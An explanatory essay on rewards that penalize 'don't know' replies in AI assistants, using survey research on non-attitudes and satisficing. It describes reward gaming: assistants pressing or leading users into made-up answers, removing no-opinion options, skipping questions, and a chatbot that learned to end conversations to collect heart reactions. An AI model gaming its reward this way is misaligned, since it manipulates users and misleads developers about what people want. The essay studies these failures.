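# Training AI assistants to get fewer "don't know" and "don't care" replies: what the reward optimizes

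## What the replies mean and why an assistant would be trained to reduce them

AI assistants that carry out tasks for people, such as booking a trip or fixing software, often have to ask what the person wants before they can start. To discourage useless questions, some developers now train these assistants with a numerical score, the reward, that drops when a user answers a question with "I don't know" or "I don't care". But an assistant can also avoid the penalty by doing anything else that stops people from saying those words, and it is unclear whether the answers people give instead reflect what they want.

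Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon, a city she has never visited. The assistant asks which neighbourhood she wants to stay in, and she says she doesn't know. It asks whether she would rather fly in the morning or the afternoon, and she says she doesn't care. It asks what she can spend on a hotel, and she says no more than 150 euros a night. Only the reply about money is a substantive answer, meaning one that takes a position. The other two are no-opinion replies, which include any answer of "don't know", "don't care", "not sure" or "no preference". These replies are useful too, because the assistant now knows that it can choose the cheaper flight and that she needs to hear about the neighbourhoods before she can pick one.

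### What a no-opinion reply can mean

In the simplest case, a person has no opinion because they have never considered the matter. Indifference sounds much the same, but it means the person would be content with any of the options. If a traveller is indifferent between two flights, the assistant can pick either one and be right. But a traveller who has no opinion about street noise may discover on the first night that they mind it a great deal.

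Older dialogue systems, which fill in a form of the user's requirements during the conversation, were designed to record indifference as an answer. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of that field, explains that the form has one value, "don't care", for a user with no preference and another for a user who has not specified anything. In the test data for *Incremental LSTM-based Dialog State Tracker* (2015), "don't care" made up a quarter of the correct labels for the type of food a user wanted, more than any single cuisine. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) treats "whatever", in reply to a question about which film to see, as an explicit instruction for the system to choose. On this view, asking again only confuses and annoys the user.

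Users may also lack the knowledge to answer, as the Lisbon traveller does with neighbourhoods. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. Rewording the question won't get a preference from this buyer, but explaining which terrain deep lugs suit might.

Other people have an opinion but don't share it. They may not think it's worth the effort, since working out how much walking they want in a day takes more thought than saying "I don't know." Or they may want to keep it private. Tufts University's *Silent Identities* raises this possibility for Americans who answer "not sure" when a survey asks whether they own a gun. They may know but not want to tell an institution they distrust.

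A no-opinion reply can also be a polite way to leave a conversation, though people who want to leave often don't reply at all. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) followed 12 people through 336 conversations with PITCH, an assistant that starts conversations about the day's plans. Participants ignored its messages in an average of 24.0% of cases and gave minimal or vague replies in 2.9%. This is a small study of one assistant, but on those figures, a reward based on the words "I don't know" would miss most of the disengagement.

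Of these states, only wanting to save effort and wanting to stop are disengagement. A user who is keeping a fact private may be paying close attention. Users who reply this way because they have no opinion, lack the knowledge or are indifferent are describing themselves accurately. The first need something concrete to react to, the second need an explanation, and the third need the assistant to decide for them.

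Builders of social chatbots have instead treated these replies as signs of disengagement. *HERALD* (Liang, Liang and Yu, 2021) presents rules that automatically label a user's reply as disengaged. The rules class "I don't care" as low interest in the topic, and "I don't know" as a reply that ends on something non-positive. The rules for that second group, which also catch a bare "no" or "yeah", covered about 20% of the replies in transcripts from one voice chatbot and under 5% in a collection of typed chats. They make an exception for a user who says "I don't know" and then names a favourite film. This reading is reasonable in small talk, where the aim is to keep a pleasant conversation going. But *HERALD* also proposes using its detector as live feedback for training, and for task-oriented systems as well as social ones. A trip planner trained on such feedback could lose reward for finding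 out that the traveller doesn't mind when she flies.

A careful human reader cannot always tell the state from the words either. In *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021), a corrected collection of dialogues for training booking systems, one user says that the hotel does not need to have internet. She may have no use for internet, or she may be happy with a hotel with or without it, and the person labelling the dialogue has to pick one interpretation.

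### How a score becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to change what the assistant does. The assistant, a language model, attempts the same task several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical score, which is the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts slightly more likely and the lower-scoring ones slightly less likely, and repeats this over many tasks. The designers' reasons for choosing the score play no part in the adjustment, so the assistant does more of any behaviour that gets more reward.

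Training an assistant to converse this way takes more conversations than developers could easily get from volunteers, so they often have a second language model, called a user simulator, play the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), an overview of such training, describes simulated users that range from cooperative to vague, emotional and persona-driven. Developers typically give the simulator a hidden brief on what the user wants and instructions for handling questions. In *UserBench* (2025), the simulator answers a direct question about a preference with a hint. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), it dismisses a question as irrelevant if its background information doesn't contain the answer.

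*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for the information its questions brought in unintentionally taught it to ask vague ones. The simulator used in training was cooperative and revealed the next part of its brief in response to vague questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The agent soon asked little else. It earned high rewards in training but did not learn to ask for the particular detail a harder task needs. The researchers had to write a stricter simulator for training.

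If the agent asked for a detail missing from the brief, the same simulator was instructed to say that it did not remember. A no-opinion reply from this kind of simulator means that the question fell outside the brief, not that a user is indifferent, tired or new to Lisbon. Since the designers wrote the brief, they can be fairly sure that the question did not help with the task.

That makes it natural to count the reply as a wasted turn. There are decent reasons to avoid wasted turns with real users too, since questions take up their time and patience. In the trip-planning setup of *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), every answer uses one unit of feedback, and the agent is told that the user may have no strong preference about some attributes of a trip. A question about one of those attributes uses as much feedback as a question that settles the hotel. Earlier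 research, which *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites, links the quality of an assistant's questions to users' engagement and satisfaction. For that paper's experiment, two researchers rated each candidate question on whether the answer could change the recommendation, and kept the best. A long run of no-opinion replies suggests that the assistant is asking questions that would have failed this screening.

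*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned this reasoning into a reward. Its system, PPP (for productivity, proactivity and personalization), treats an "I don't know" as a wasted interaction because the user has to think about the question and the reply gives the agent no new information. PPP subtracts from the agent's score for each question that gets this reply.

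### What lies behind a converted answer

Suppose an assistant has been trained with such a reward. Instead of asking the Lisbon traveller which neighbourhood she wants, it now asks whether she would prefer the old quarter on the hill or somewhere flat by the river, and she says the old quarter. Her reply is a converted answer, meaning a substantive answer from someone who would have given a no-opinion reply if the assistant had worded the question differently.

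Perhaps she has always liked old quarters and the first wording failed to bring that to mind, in which case the assistant has recovered a preference she already had. Perhaps she had no view until she pictured the two places and then formed one. Or perhaps she named the option that came first because the assistant seemed to be waiting for her to choose. Her reply in the transcript and the reward are the same in all three cases. The central question about such rewards is whether they mostly produce recovered preferences, newly formed ones, or answers with no opinion behind them.

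Psychologists and survey researchers have names for most of the behaviours involved. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, partly from what the question and the options bring to mind. For example, a traveller who has never thought about balconies may find that she wants one after seeing two photographs. A non-attitude is a substantive answer from someone who has no opinion. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues study an extreme form, in which survey respondents give opinions on things that do not exist. Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to save the effort of working out an accurate one, as when a user takes the first of four hotels without reading about the rest. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or say yes to a question regardless of its content, so a user who says yes to a quiet hotel would also have said yes to a lively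 one.

Satisficing makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a person avoiding effort might say either "the old quarter" or "I don't know". *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) sets out two rival views of a no-opinion option, which is an explicit choice to decline to give an opinion. The option may relieve people without opinions of the pressure to invent one, or it may excuse people who do have opinions from the work of reporting them. A reward against no-opinion replies leads people to make up answers if the first view is right, and to say what they think if the second is.

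Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these distinctions to AI training, where developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and treat them as preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues rank responses by how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, constructed preferences reveal something, and genuine preferences reveal the most. They write that a genuine preference tends to last over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, and predict what the person actually chooses. Checking whether a preference lasts requires a retest, which means asking the same person the same question again later. These signs do not settle every case. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap heavily, and a traveller who formed her preference a minute ago may well fail a retest even though she meant what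 she said.

### Assistants and survey interviewers

Survey research is relevant because interviewers have also long had instructions to reduce no-opinion replies. In its manual for a 1982–84 health survey, the CDC, the US public health agency, told interviewers not to settle too quickly for a "don't know". They were to probe, or ask again, at least once before accepting the reply, by waiting in expectant silence or saying that they just wanted the person's own ideas. But they were not to force an answer, and if the person said "don't know" a second time, they were to record that and go on. Probes also had to be neutral. If someone answered "a couple of years", an interviewer could ask "How many years is that?" but not "So you'd say 2 years?", which suggests an answer.

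It is not obvious which follow-up questions are neutral. Gallup, the polling company, considers it neutral to ask whether a person leans more toward one answer or another. The CDC warned interviewers against asking whether a respondent meant this or that, because the respondent might have meant something else. The two rules can coexist, since a pollster's probe may only repeat choices already in the original question. But the assistant's question about the hill or the river breaks the CDC's older rule, because it introduces two options that the traveller never mentioned and leaves out the rest of Lisbon. Gallup also reports a worry among researchers that people simply guess when probed on questions of fact.

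No-opinion replies also carry information about the people who do answer. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) found that, across 161 questions from 11 surveys, the percentage of people saying "don't know" could explain about half the variation in the others' average confidence in their answers. An interviewer who pressed everyone until nobody said "don't know" would presumably lose that information, as would the developer of an assistant that did the same.

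The comparison between interviewers and assistants is weak in some places, though. When an interviewer records a non-attitude as an answer, it adds a small error to a percentage, but an assistant may act on that answer and book a hotel. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents acted without confirmation after training with simulated users, and warns that this could harm users who don't state much of what they need, many of whom have little experience with technology. When a "don't know" is turned into an answer that reflects no real preference, the answer does more damage if no one checks it before money is spent.

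An assistant can also teach, which an interviewer should not do. When Saracay and colleagues had people shop for a sweater, most of those who asked for examples or an explanation went on to state a preference. The explanation may be the most useful part of the conversation for a shopper, whereas an interviewer who explained the subject of an opinion survey until the respondent took a side would spoil the measurement. So evidence that an assistant changed people's answers does not by itself count against the assistant.

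An assistant can also adapt to each person. Survey interviewers read the same words to everyone so that researchers can compare the answers. Sun and colleagues instead trained an assistant on simulated users with different preferences about how it asks questions, and rewarded it for adapting to each user. Training can also try many more wordings than a survey experiment, which compares a few fixed ones, and keep those that get answers. If rewording a question can turn some "don't know" replies into answers on a questionnaire, an assistant trained this way will probably convert more of them, so the survey results may understate the effect.

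## What the reward pays for

A reward against no-opinion replies has two parts. Let S stand for the assistant's success at the task, N for the number of no-opinion replies in the conversation, and λ for the penalty on each one. The reward is then:

R = S − λN

In PPP, Sun and colleagues set λ at 0.1 and scored success from 0 to 1, so each "I don't know" reply lowered the reward by a tenth of the score for full success. They also subtracted 0.5 for any question that would make the user look something up, and added 0.05 if every question was easy to answer. They counted totals below 0 as 0, so an agent that had failed the task lost almost nothing by getting more "I don't know" replies, and the penalty mainly affected attempts that had at least partly succeeded.

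Under this formula, asking a question increases the reward on average only if g is larger than λd, where g is the amount that asking raises expected success and d is the probability of a no-opinion reply. With λ at 0.1, a question that half of all users can't answer has to raise expected success by more than 0.05. A question that everyone can answer incurs no penalty, even if the answer makes no difference to the result.

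For a simulated user, developers can measure S by comparing the result with the brief they wrote. They have no brief for a real traveller. If they check her booking against what she told the assistant instead, S is as high when the booking matches an answer she made up as when it matches one she meant.

### Ways to raise the score

An assistant can choose questions that the user can answer. The Lisbon traveller can't name a neighbourhood, but she knows her budget and how she feels about climbing stairs, and those answers rule out many hotels. PPP's training seems to have had this effect. The average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, while the number that got an "I don't know" rose at first and then fell. Without the penalty, the agent asked more and more questions that the simulated user couldn't answer or had to research. The change helps users as long as the assistant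 doesn't avoid a subject just because it is hard to talk about. If it never mentions neighbourhoods, R falls only when S includes whether she liked where she stayed.

The assistant can also ask about the same subject in a way that is easier to answer. *When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, gives the example of someone who wants help with an email. She may not respond well if asked whether the email is polite, but she can say whether it should open with a greeting. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a film recommender to start with broad questions, such as the genre, and ask about directors later. Both methods save the user work. But they also make it easier to answer without thinking, and N is the same whether the user recognised what she wanted or took the nearest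 option.

Explaining the options before asking takes longer, but it can give the user a reason to prefer one. Once the traveller hears that the old quarter is steep and the riverside is flat, she chooses the riverside because of her bad knee. An assistant that described the views from the old quarter and left out the steps would get just as many answers, so N does not distinguish a fair explanation from a slanted one.

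Users also answer trivial questions, so the reward doesn't penalize an assistant for asking them. For example, an assistant can look attentive by asking whether the user would like a confirmation by email. OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, warn that trivial questions may waste the user's time, and suggest stating an assumption that the user can correct.

Asking nothing guarantees that N is zero. This suits the user when the guess is good or the matter is small. S should fall when the guess is bad, but on many tasks it doesn't fall reliably, because a lucky guess scores the same as a careful question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where luck rarely helps. Each programming or database task has three to five pieces of necessary information removed or obscured, and the agent can ask a simulated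 colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 86% to 5%, and its questions covered only 14% of the gaps. The experiment didn't penalize "I don't know" replies, so these models were already inclined to guess before any such penalty.

More thinking time may not help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, reasoning models asked very few questions at their higher effort settings and apparently used the extra effort to improve their answers to the request as they understood it. Sun and colleagues anticipated this problem in their measure of user effort, which puts a session in the worst category if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything.

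An assistant can discourage the no-opinion reply itself. It might show two buttons and no third one for "no preference", or answer "I don't know" with "I need a choice before I can continue". This pressure may help a user who had a preference and couldn't be bothered to express it, but it also forces a user without one to give an answer, and N falls equally in both cases.

Suggesting an answer works similarly. "Most visitors love the old quarter. Shall I book there?" will get a yes from people who want it and from people who tend to agree with anything. A considerate assistant would also say almost exactly this to state an assumption the user can correct. The suggestion does little harm if the assistant treats the user's yes as permission to go ahead and leaves the booking easy to change. It does more harm if the assistant treats the yes as a firm requirement and stops looking at other areas,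 but the reward R is the same in both cases.

The crudest way to get fewer "don't know" and "don't care" replies is to end the conversation, since a user who has left doesn't reply. Something similar happened at Meta when Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of its chatbot to attract more heart reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They tested each version on at least a million live prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. Even the version with a third as much weight on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

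Before this training, the heart measure's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users actually gave, across ten earlier models that nobody had trained to get hearts. A measure can track satisfaction well among ordinary models and stop doing so once models are trained to raise it. Meta's case differs from a penalty on "I don't know", because it rewarded a pleasant signal and users didn't leave out of annoyance. But if developers score only the trips that users finish planning, a traveller who gives up halfway is counted in neither S nor N.

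### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose an assistant asks 100 users a plainly worded question about where to stay. Sixty answer readily, 20 have a preference but say "I don't know" to avoid the effort of working it out, and 20 have no preference. Two trained assistants each get answers from 20 of the 40 users who didn't answer the plain question, but not the same 20.

| | Answer readily | Have a preference, but say "I don't know" | Have no preference |
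|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Assistant 1 converts | n/a | 16 | 4 |
| Assistant 2 converts | n/a | 4 | 16 |

Assistant 1 words the question so that it is easier to answer, while Assistant 2 suggests a neighbourhood and waits for the user to say yes. Both cut the number of no-opinion replies from 40 to 20. With λ at 0.1, this reduces each assistant's total penalty over the 100 users by 2 points. If developers measure success against what users said, the two assistants receive the same reward.

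Both assistants end up with 80 substantive answers, but Assistant 1's are much more useful. Only 4 of them have no preference behind them, compared with 16 of Assistant 2's. Of the 20 users who still tell Assistant 1 that they don't know, 16 really have no preference. Only 4 of the 20 who say this to Assistant 2 have none, so the other 16 could have given it a substantive answer.

A success score based on what users really want would favour Assistant 1, which learns 12 more real preferences than Assistant 2. If an assistant without an answer guesses right half the time, Assistant 1 places 6 more people in the right neighbourhood. But the score would reflect this only if someone found out afterwards where those people had wanted to be.

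### What a retest can recover

Developers could try to find out by asking again. Suppose they ask everyone the question in neutral wording, note who says "I don't know", and let the assistant follow up with those people. Any substantive answer it then gets counts as converted. A week later, they ask the neutral question again, with two neighbourhoods to choose from. For illustration, assume that people with a real preference repeat their answer 90% of the time, and that people with non-attitudes repeat theirs 50% of the time, as if they were tossing a coin.

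Let s be the share of converted answers with a real preference behind them, and r the share that people repeat. Then:

r = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s

Solving for s gives:

s = (r − 0.5) / 0.4

Users repeat 82% of Assistant 1's converted answers and 58% of Assistant 2's, which gives real shares of 80% and 20%, respectively. Both estimates are correct, and the developers got them without knowing which individual users had a preference.

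The method needs a lot of people because dividing by 0.4 makes any error in r two and a half times as large. With only 20 converted answers, the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 42 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 1,400. The result also depends on the two assumed rates. People who had to be coaxed into answering may hold weaker preferences than those who answered readily. If their real preferences repeat only 80% of the time, users repeat 74% of Assistant 1's converted answers, and the formula puts the real share at 60% instead of 80%.

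Constructed preferences, which people form during the conversation, don't fit the formula well either. If people repeat these preferences 70% of the time, the formula counts each one as half a real preference.

A worse problem arises if users remember the assistant's suggestion. A user who agreed to the old quarter last week may repeat that answer because they remember giving it. Suppose this raises the repeat rate for Assistant 2's non-attitudes from 50% to 80%. Users now repeat 82% of its converted answers, the same as for Assistant 1, so the formula gives 80% as the share that are real, although the true share is still 20%. Users can repeat an answer because they have a preference or because they remember a suggestion, and r does not distinguish between the two.

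Randomizing the suggestion helps here. The economists Goldin and Reck developed the underlying argument for choices with a default option, and *Time is Knowledge* (2024) summarizes it. They assume that some people always choose what they prefer, while others always take the default. If so, anyone who chooses against the default is choosing what they prefer.

Applying this to Assistant 2 means suggesting the old quarter to a random half of users and the riverside to the other half. Suppose its 4 converted users with a real preference divide evenly between the two areas, and the other 16 accept any suggestion. When the assistant suggests the old quarter, 18 out of 20 choose it. When it suggests the riverside, 2 out of 20 choose the old quarter. So 10% choose the old quarter whatever the assistant suggests, and 10% choose the riverside, for a total of 20% with a real preference. The other 80%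 choose whichever area the assistant suggests.

The same randomization shows whether a suggestion still affects choices at the retest. With the 80% repeat rate for non-attitudes, 74% of those who first heard the old quarter suggested choose it when the retest question is worded neutrally, compared with 26% of those who first heard the riverside suggested. The suggestions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with the same preferences, and the 48-point gap comes from the suggestion. If the suggestion had no lasting effect, both figures would be 50%.

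Developers would have to compare everyone who got a follow-up, including those who still said "I don't know", because a suggestion can affect who answers as well as what they say. Goldin and Reck's assumption is also strict. Someone who prefers the riverside but accepts the suggestion to be polite looks the same as someone with no preference. The experiment measures how many answers the suggestion decided, but not whether a traveller who came to like the old quarter because of the suggestion would regret staying there.

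### When the user really doesn't care

Penalizing "I don't care" can also cost an indifferent user money. Suppose a morning flight to Lisbon costs 140 euros, an afternoon flight costs 90, and the traveller is happy with either. If she says so, the assistant books the afternoon flight and gets a reward of 0.9, having lost 0.1 for her "don't care" reply. If it presses her until she says "morning, I suppose", it books the morning flight and gets the full 1.0, but she pays 50 euros more for a flight she doesn't prefer.

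The assistant could avoid the penalty by not asking about times, which would be fine if it knew in advance that the traveller had no preference. Suppose 70 out of 100 travellers have none, and the other 30 have a meeting or a child to collect from school. Asking everyone then incurs an average penalty of 0.07, all of it from the 70 with no preference. This may be enough to stop the assistant from asking the 30 who need the question.

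Some training setups explicitly make these replies accurate. Montazeralghaem and colleagues instructed their simulated user to say "I don't know" whenever the profile didn't contain the answer, assuming that the person had no specific preference. Penalizing that reply would penalize the recommender for learning something true about the profile.

A retest with only two choices can't distinguish users who are indifferent from those who have never thought about the question. If they have to pick a time, both will repeat their first answer in about half of retests. Adding a "no preference" option would help, since indifferent users should choose it consistently.

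### Scoring the decision instead

Decision theory offers another way to score a question, called the value of information, which is how much the assistant can expect the answer to improve its final decision. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model calculates this before each question. The model estimates how good its best action would be if it acted now. It then considers each possible answer, estimates how good its best action would be after hearing it, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is this average minus the value of acting now. After subtracting a penalty c for the user's effort, the assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

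Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller would prefer the old quarter, and that the right neighbourhood is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Booking now is worth 0.6. If she is certain to know her preference, asking raises the expected value to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If there is an even chance that she will say "I don't know", the question is still worth 0.2, well above a penalty of 0.05 for asking. A question about confirmation emails is sure to get an answer but is worth nothing, so the penalty makes its net value negative, whereas R would not penalize it.

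The calculation also credits an "I don't care" reply with however much it improves the decision. If the assistant had been about to book the morning flight to be safe, that reply saves the traveller 50 euros, and the value of the question includes the saving.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Across different penalties per question, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method can also account for the stakes, and they made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. To keep the calculation manageable, they limited it to questions with a fixed list of answers. Unless that list includes "I don't know" and "I don't care", the assistant will overestimate what it can learn from users who don't know the answer or have no preference.

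Maximizing the value of information differs from reducing uncertainty, which is a more common target. An assistant could become much surer of the traveller's taste in architecture without changing which hotel it books. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares the two on ambiguous factual questions. Methods aimed at reducing uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with one of the models. On household cooking tasks, the value-based method satisfied 56–59% of the simulated user's preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask, which satisfied 44%.

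That method also takes into account that users can correct mistakes. If the traveller can cancel a hotel without charge, showing her a booking may teach the assistant as much as asking a question would, and it lets her see what she is getting. The assistant should ask first if the booking is non-refundable. In the experiment where simulated users could correct answers, this was the only method that reduced the combined number of questions and corrections. Real users, who were not part of the tests, may be less willing than simulated ones to point out a mistake.

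Developers can use the same idea as a training reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, reward the result directly. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and trained an assistant to write a complete description after questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered. The only penalty for an unhelpful reply was that it used up one of the assistant's limited number of questions.

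They then asked 76 people to use the assistant to recreate a photograph. With the trained version, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained version. Their images were also closer to the original. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and an automated summary suggested that fewer of them were yes-or-no questions and that people hedged and speculated less in their answers. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to ask better questions without any penalty on "I don't know" replies. But participants could see the photograph throughout. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real requests often involve preferences that are uncertain or still changing, details where some variation is fine, and choices that users want the assistant to make.

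### Charging for time, and guessing from other people

Sun and colleagues meant their penalty to save users effort, but answering a question also takes effort, and comparing two neighbourhoods may well take longer than saying "I don't know". If developers applied the same penalty to every question, whatever the reply, getting an answer instead of "don't know" or "don't care" would raise an assistant's reward only if the answer improved the result.

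Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, break the burden of a question down further. They model several agents working for one person, with separate penalties for interrupting her, for the time she takes to answer, for each period a task remains unfinished, and for each search an agent makes through existing records. An agent could search the traveller's old bookings to see when she usually flies, and withdraw its question if it finds out before she replies. Asking early is sometimes better because the agent can do other work while it waits. In simulations, their method for coordinating the agents reduced penalties by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model accounts for the person's time, but it assumes she always knows the answer, so it can't be used to value a no-opinion reply.

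A simpler approach is to give the assistant an allowance of questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) describes training agents that could ask a set number of questions, relevant or not, and lost reward only for going over. Within the allowance, a question answered with "I don't know" therefore carried no penalty. Larger allowances led to more completed tasks and more unnecessary questions.

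Trinh and colleagues use a single score to penalize both needless questions and unresolved gaps. It combines the share of questions that address a real gap with the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and a low figure for either lowers the score. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%, and an agent that never asks scores zero. This scoring works because annotators listed the gaps beforehand, and each gap had one correct answer.

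When an assistant doesn't ask, it usually fills in the blanks with what other people like. Park and colleagues study this trade-off mathematically. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but departs from the group's taste on each item with probability p. The assistant asks about k items and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's benefit is:

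U = n − k − B

Suppose there are ten preferences, two groups of equal size and p = 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half the preferences wrong on average, so the average U is 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average U to about 7.4. A second question lowers it to about 6.6, because it reveals little more and asking it still subtracts 1. If p is 0.4, group membership is such a weak guide to a person's preferences that the best policy is to guess without asking any questions.

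When one group is much larger, the minority can be served badly. Suppose 90% of travellers belong to the majority, there are only three preferences to fill in, and p is again 0.1. Guessing the majority's taste gives an average benefit of 2.46, while asking even one question caps the benefit at 2. So the assistant should never ask, and a traveller from the minority gets an average benefit of 0.3. Park and colleagues show that giving more weight to the worst-off users can change how much the assistant should ask, though it doesn't always mean asking more. In data on 5,000 people's sushi preferences, asking about 4 of the 10 types was best for the average user, while a strong aversion to inequality made it best to ask about 9 or all 10.

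Their model assumes that users know their own preferences. If users can answer "I don't know" and the assistant is penalized when they do, the bias toward majority tastes can get worse. Newcomers are more likely to give a no-opinion reply, so a question needs a larger expected benefit to be worth asking a newcomer than an experienced traveller. An assistant that can recognize newcomers will then ask them fewer questions and plan more of their trips around what other visitors liked.

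Developers could instead give full credit for every accurate reply, including an accurate "I don't know" or "I don't care". In the example of 100 users, plain wording gets 80 accurate replies: 60 from the people who answer readily and 20 from those who correctly say they have no preference. Assistant 1 raises the total to 92, because it recovers 16 real preferences and gets 4 empty answers. Assistant 2 lowers it to 68. The two assistants were tied under R, but this score ranks Assistant 1 above the untrained assistant and Assistant 2 below it. Developers can easily calculate the score for a simulated user, because the brief records which preferences exist, but they would have to estimate it for real people, using randomized wording and retests.

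## Survey experiments that offer or remove a no-opinion option

Survey researchers have long used randomized wording to find out how many people will answer a question only if they aren't offered a no-opinion option. They split a sample at random and ask both halves the same question, but give only one half the option. Because the split is random, any large difference between the two halves' answers must come from the option.

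In 1974 the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American attitudes, asked 745 people whether the courts in their area dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. It asked another 723 people the same question, but added "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report that 6.8% said "don't know" to the plain version, and 29.0% did when the question included the no-opinion option.

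Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who first analysed the experiment, called the people who account for this difference "floaters". A floater says "don't know" when a question offers a no-opinion option and takes a side when it doesn't. About 22% of the sample floated on the courts question, within the usual range of 20 to 25 percentage points given in *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research. When a floater takes a side, that is a converted answer, like the Lisbon traveller's choice of the old quarter after the assistant had named it.

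Nobody can tell which individuals in the plain-question half would have taken the option, but subtracting one half's results from the other's shows how floaters answered as a group. Of every 100 people who got the plain version, 77.9 said "not harshly enough", compared with 60.3 of every 100 who were offered the option, so floaters supplied 17.6 of these answers. They supplied another 4.6 saying that the courts were too harsh or about right. About 79% of floaters therefore called the courts too lenient, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points, compared with 85% of people who gave an opinion despite having the option. If every floater had tossed a coin, about 50% of them would have called the courts too lenient.

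The floaters may not have had real opinions. "Not harshly enough" was the last choice people heard in the plain version, so some may have repeated it without thinking. Others may have repeated a complaint they had heard many times without considering whether it was true.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) explains why comparing two versions of a question shows whether the wording matters, but usually not which wording is better. Researchers can, in principle, check what someone says about their hourly pay against an outside source, but no outside source contains their true opinion of the courts. To judge which wording is better, researchers also need a theory of why some people give an opinion only when the question doesn't offer a no-opinion option, and that theory must predict something else they can measure.

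### Why someone with an opinion might say "don't know"

The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). It starts from the work that a careful answer takes. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the government should cut taxes even if that means putting off other important things. A careful respondent works out what the question means, recalls what she knows and feels about taxes and public services, weighs these, and picks the option closest to her judgement. Few people will do this for every question in an hour-long interview, and the rest satisfice at least some of the time.

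In weak satisficing, a person goes through all these steps carelessly. She might recall only one or two considerations and settle for the first option that seems acceptable, or agree with a statement because reasons to agree come to mind first. In strong satisficing, she skips the recalling and weighing and looks for an answer that nobody will challenge, such as "don't know". She could also favour keeping things as they are, give every item on a list the same rating, or choose at random.

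Krosnick summarized the conditions for satisficing in a rough formula:

likelihood of satisficing = task difficulty / (ability × motivation)

A question is harder if it uses unfamiliar words or requires a long search through memory. Ability includes general skill at complicated thinking, practice thinking about the subject, and already having an opinion. Motivation depends on how much the subject matters to the person, whether the survey seems worthwhile, and how tired they are. These quantities have no common units, so nobody can put numbers into the formula, and it is mainly useful for showing how they combine. A hard question does little damage when the respondent is able and interested, but much more when she is neither.

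"Don't know" is only one of the shortcuts on the list. If an interviewer removes the option, a satisficer may think about the question or may switch to another shortcut, such as picking an answer at random, which is just as easy. Satisficing theory implies that there are real opinions to recover, but it does not by itself imply that removing the option recovers them. Researchers still have to check what people do instead.

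### What researchers would expect to see

The older non-attitude view is that the option mostly lets people without opinions say so. The satisficing view predicts different results for the two halves of a sample.

| Measure | If the option mostly removes non-attitudes | If the option mostly invites satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency at a retest | Higher with the option | About the same |
| Links between answers and other things about the person | Stronger with the option | About the same |
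| Confidence of the people who answer | Higher with the option | No clear expectation |
| Balance of opinion | Nearer 50–50 without the option | About the same |
| Who takes the option | People who know little about the subject | People with less ability or motivation, especially on hard questions |

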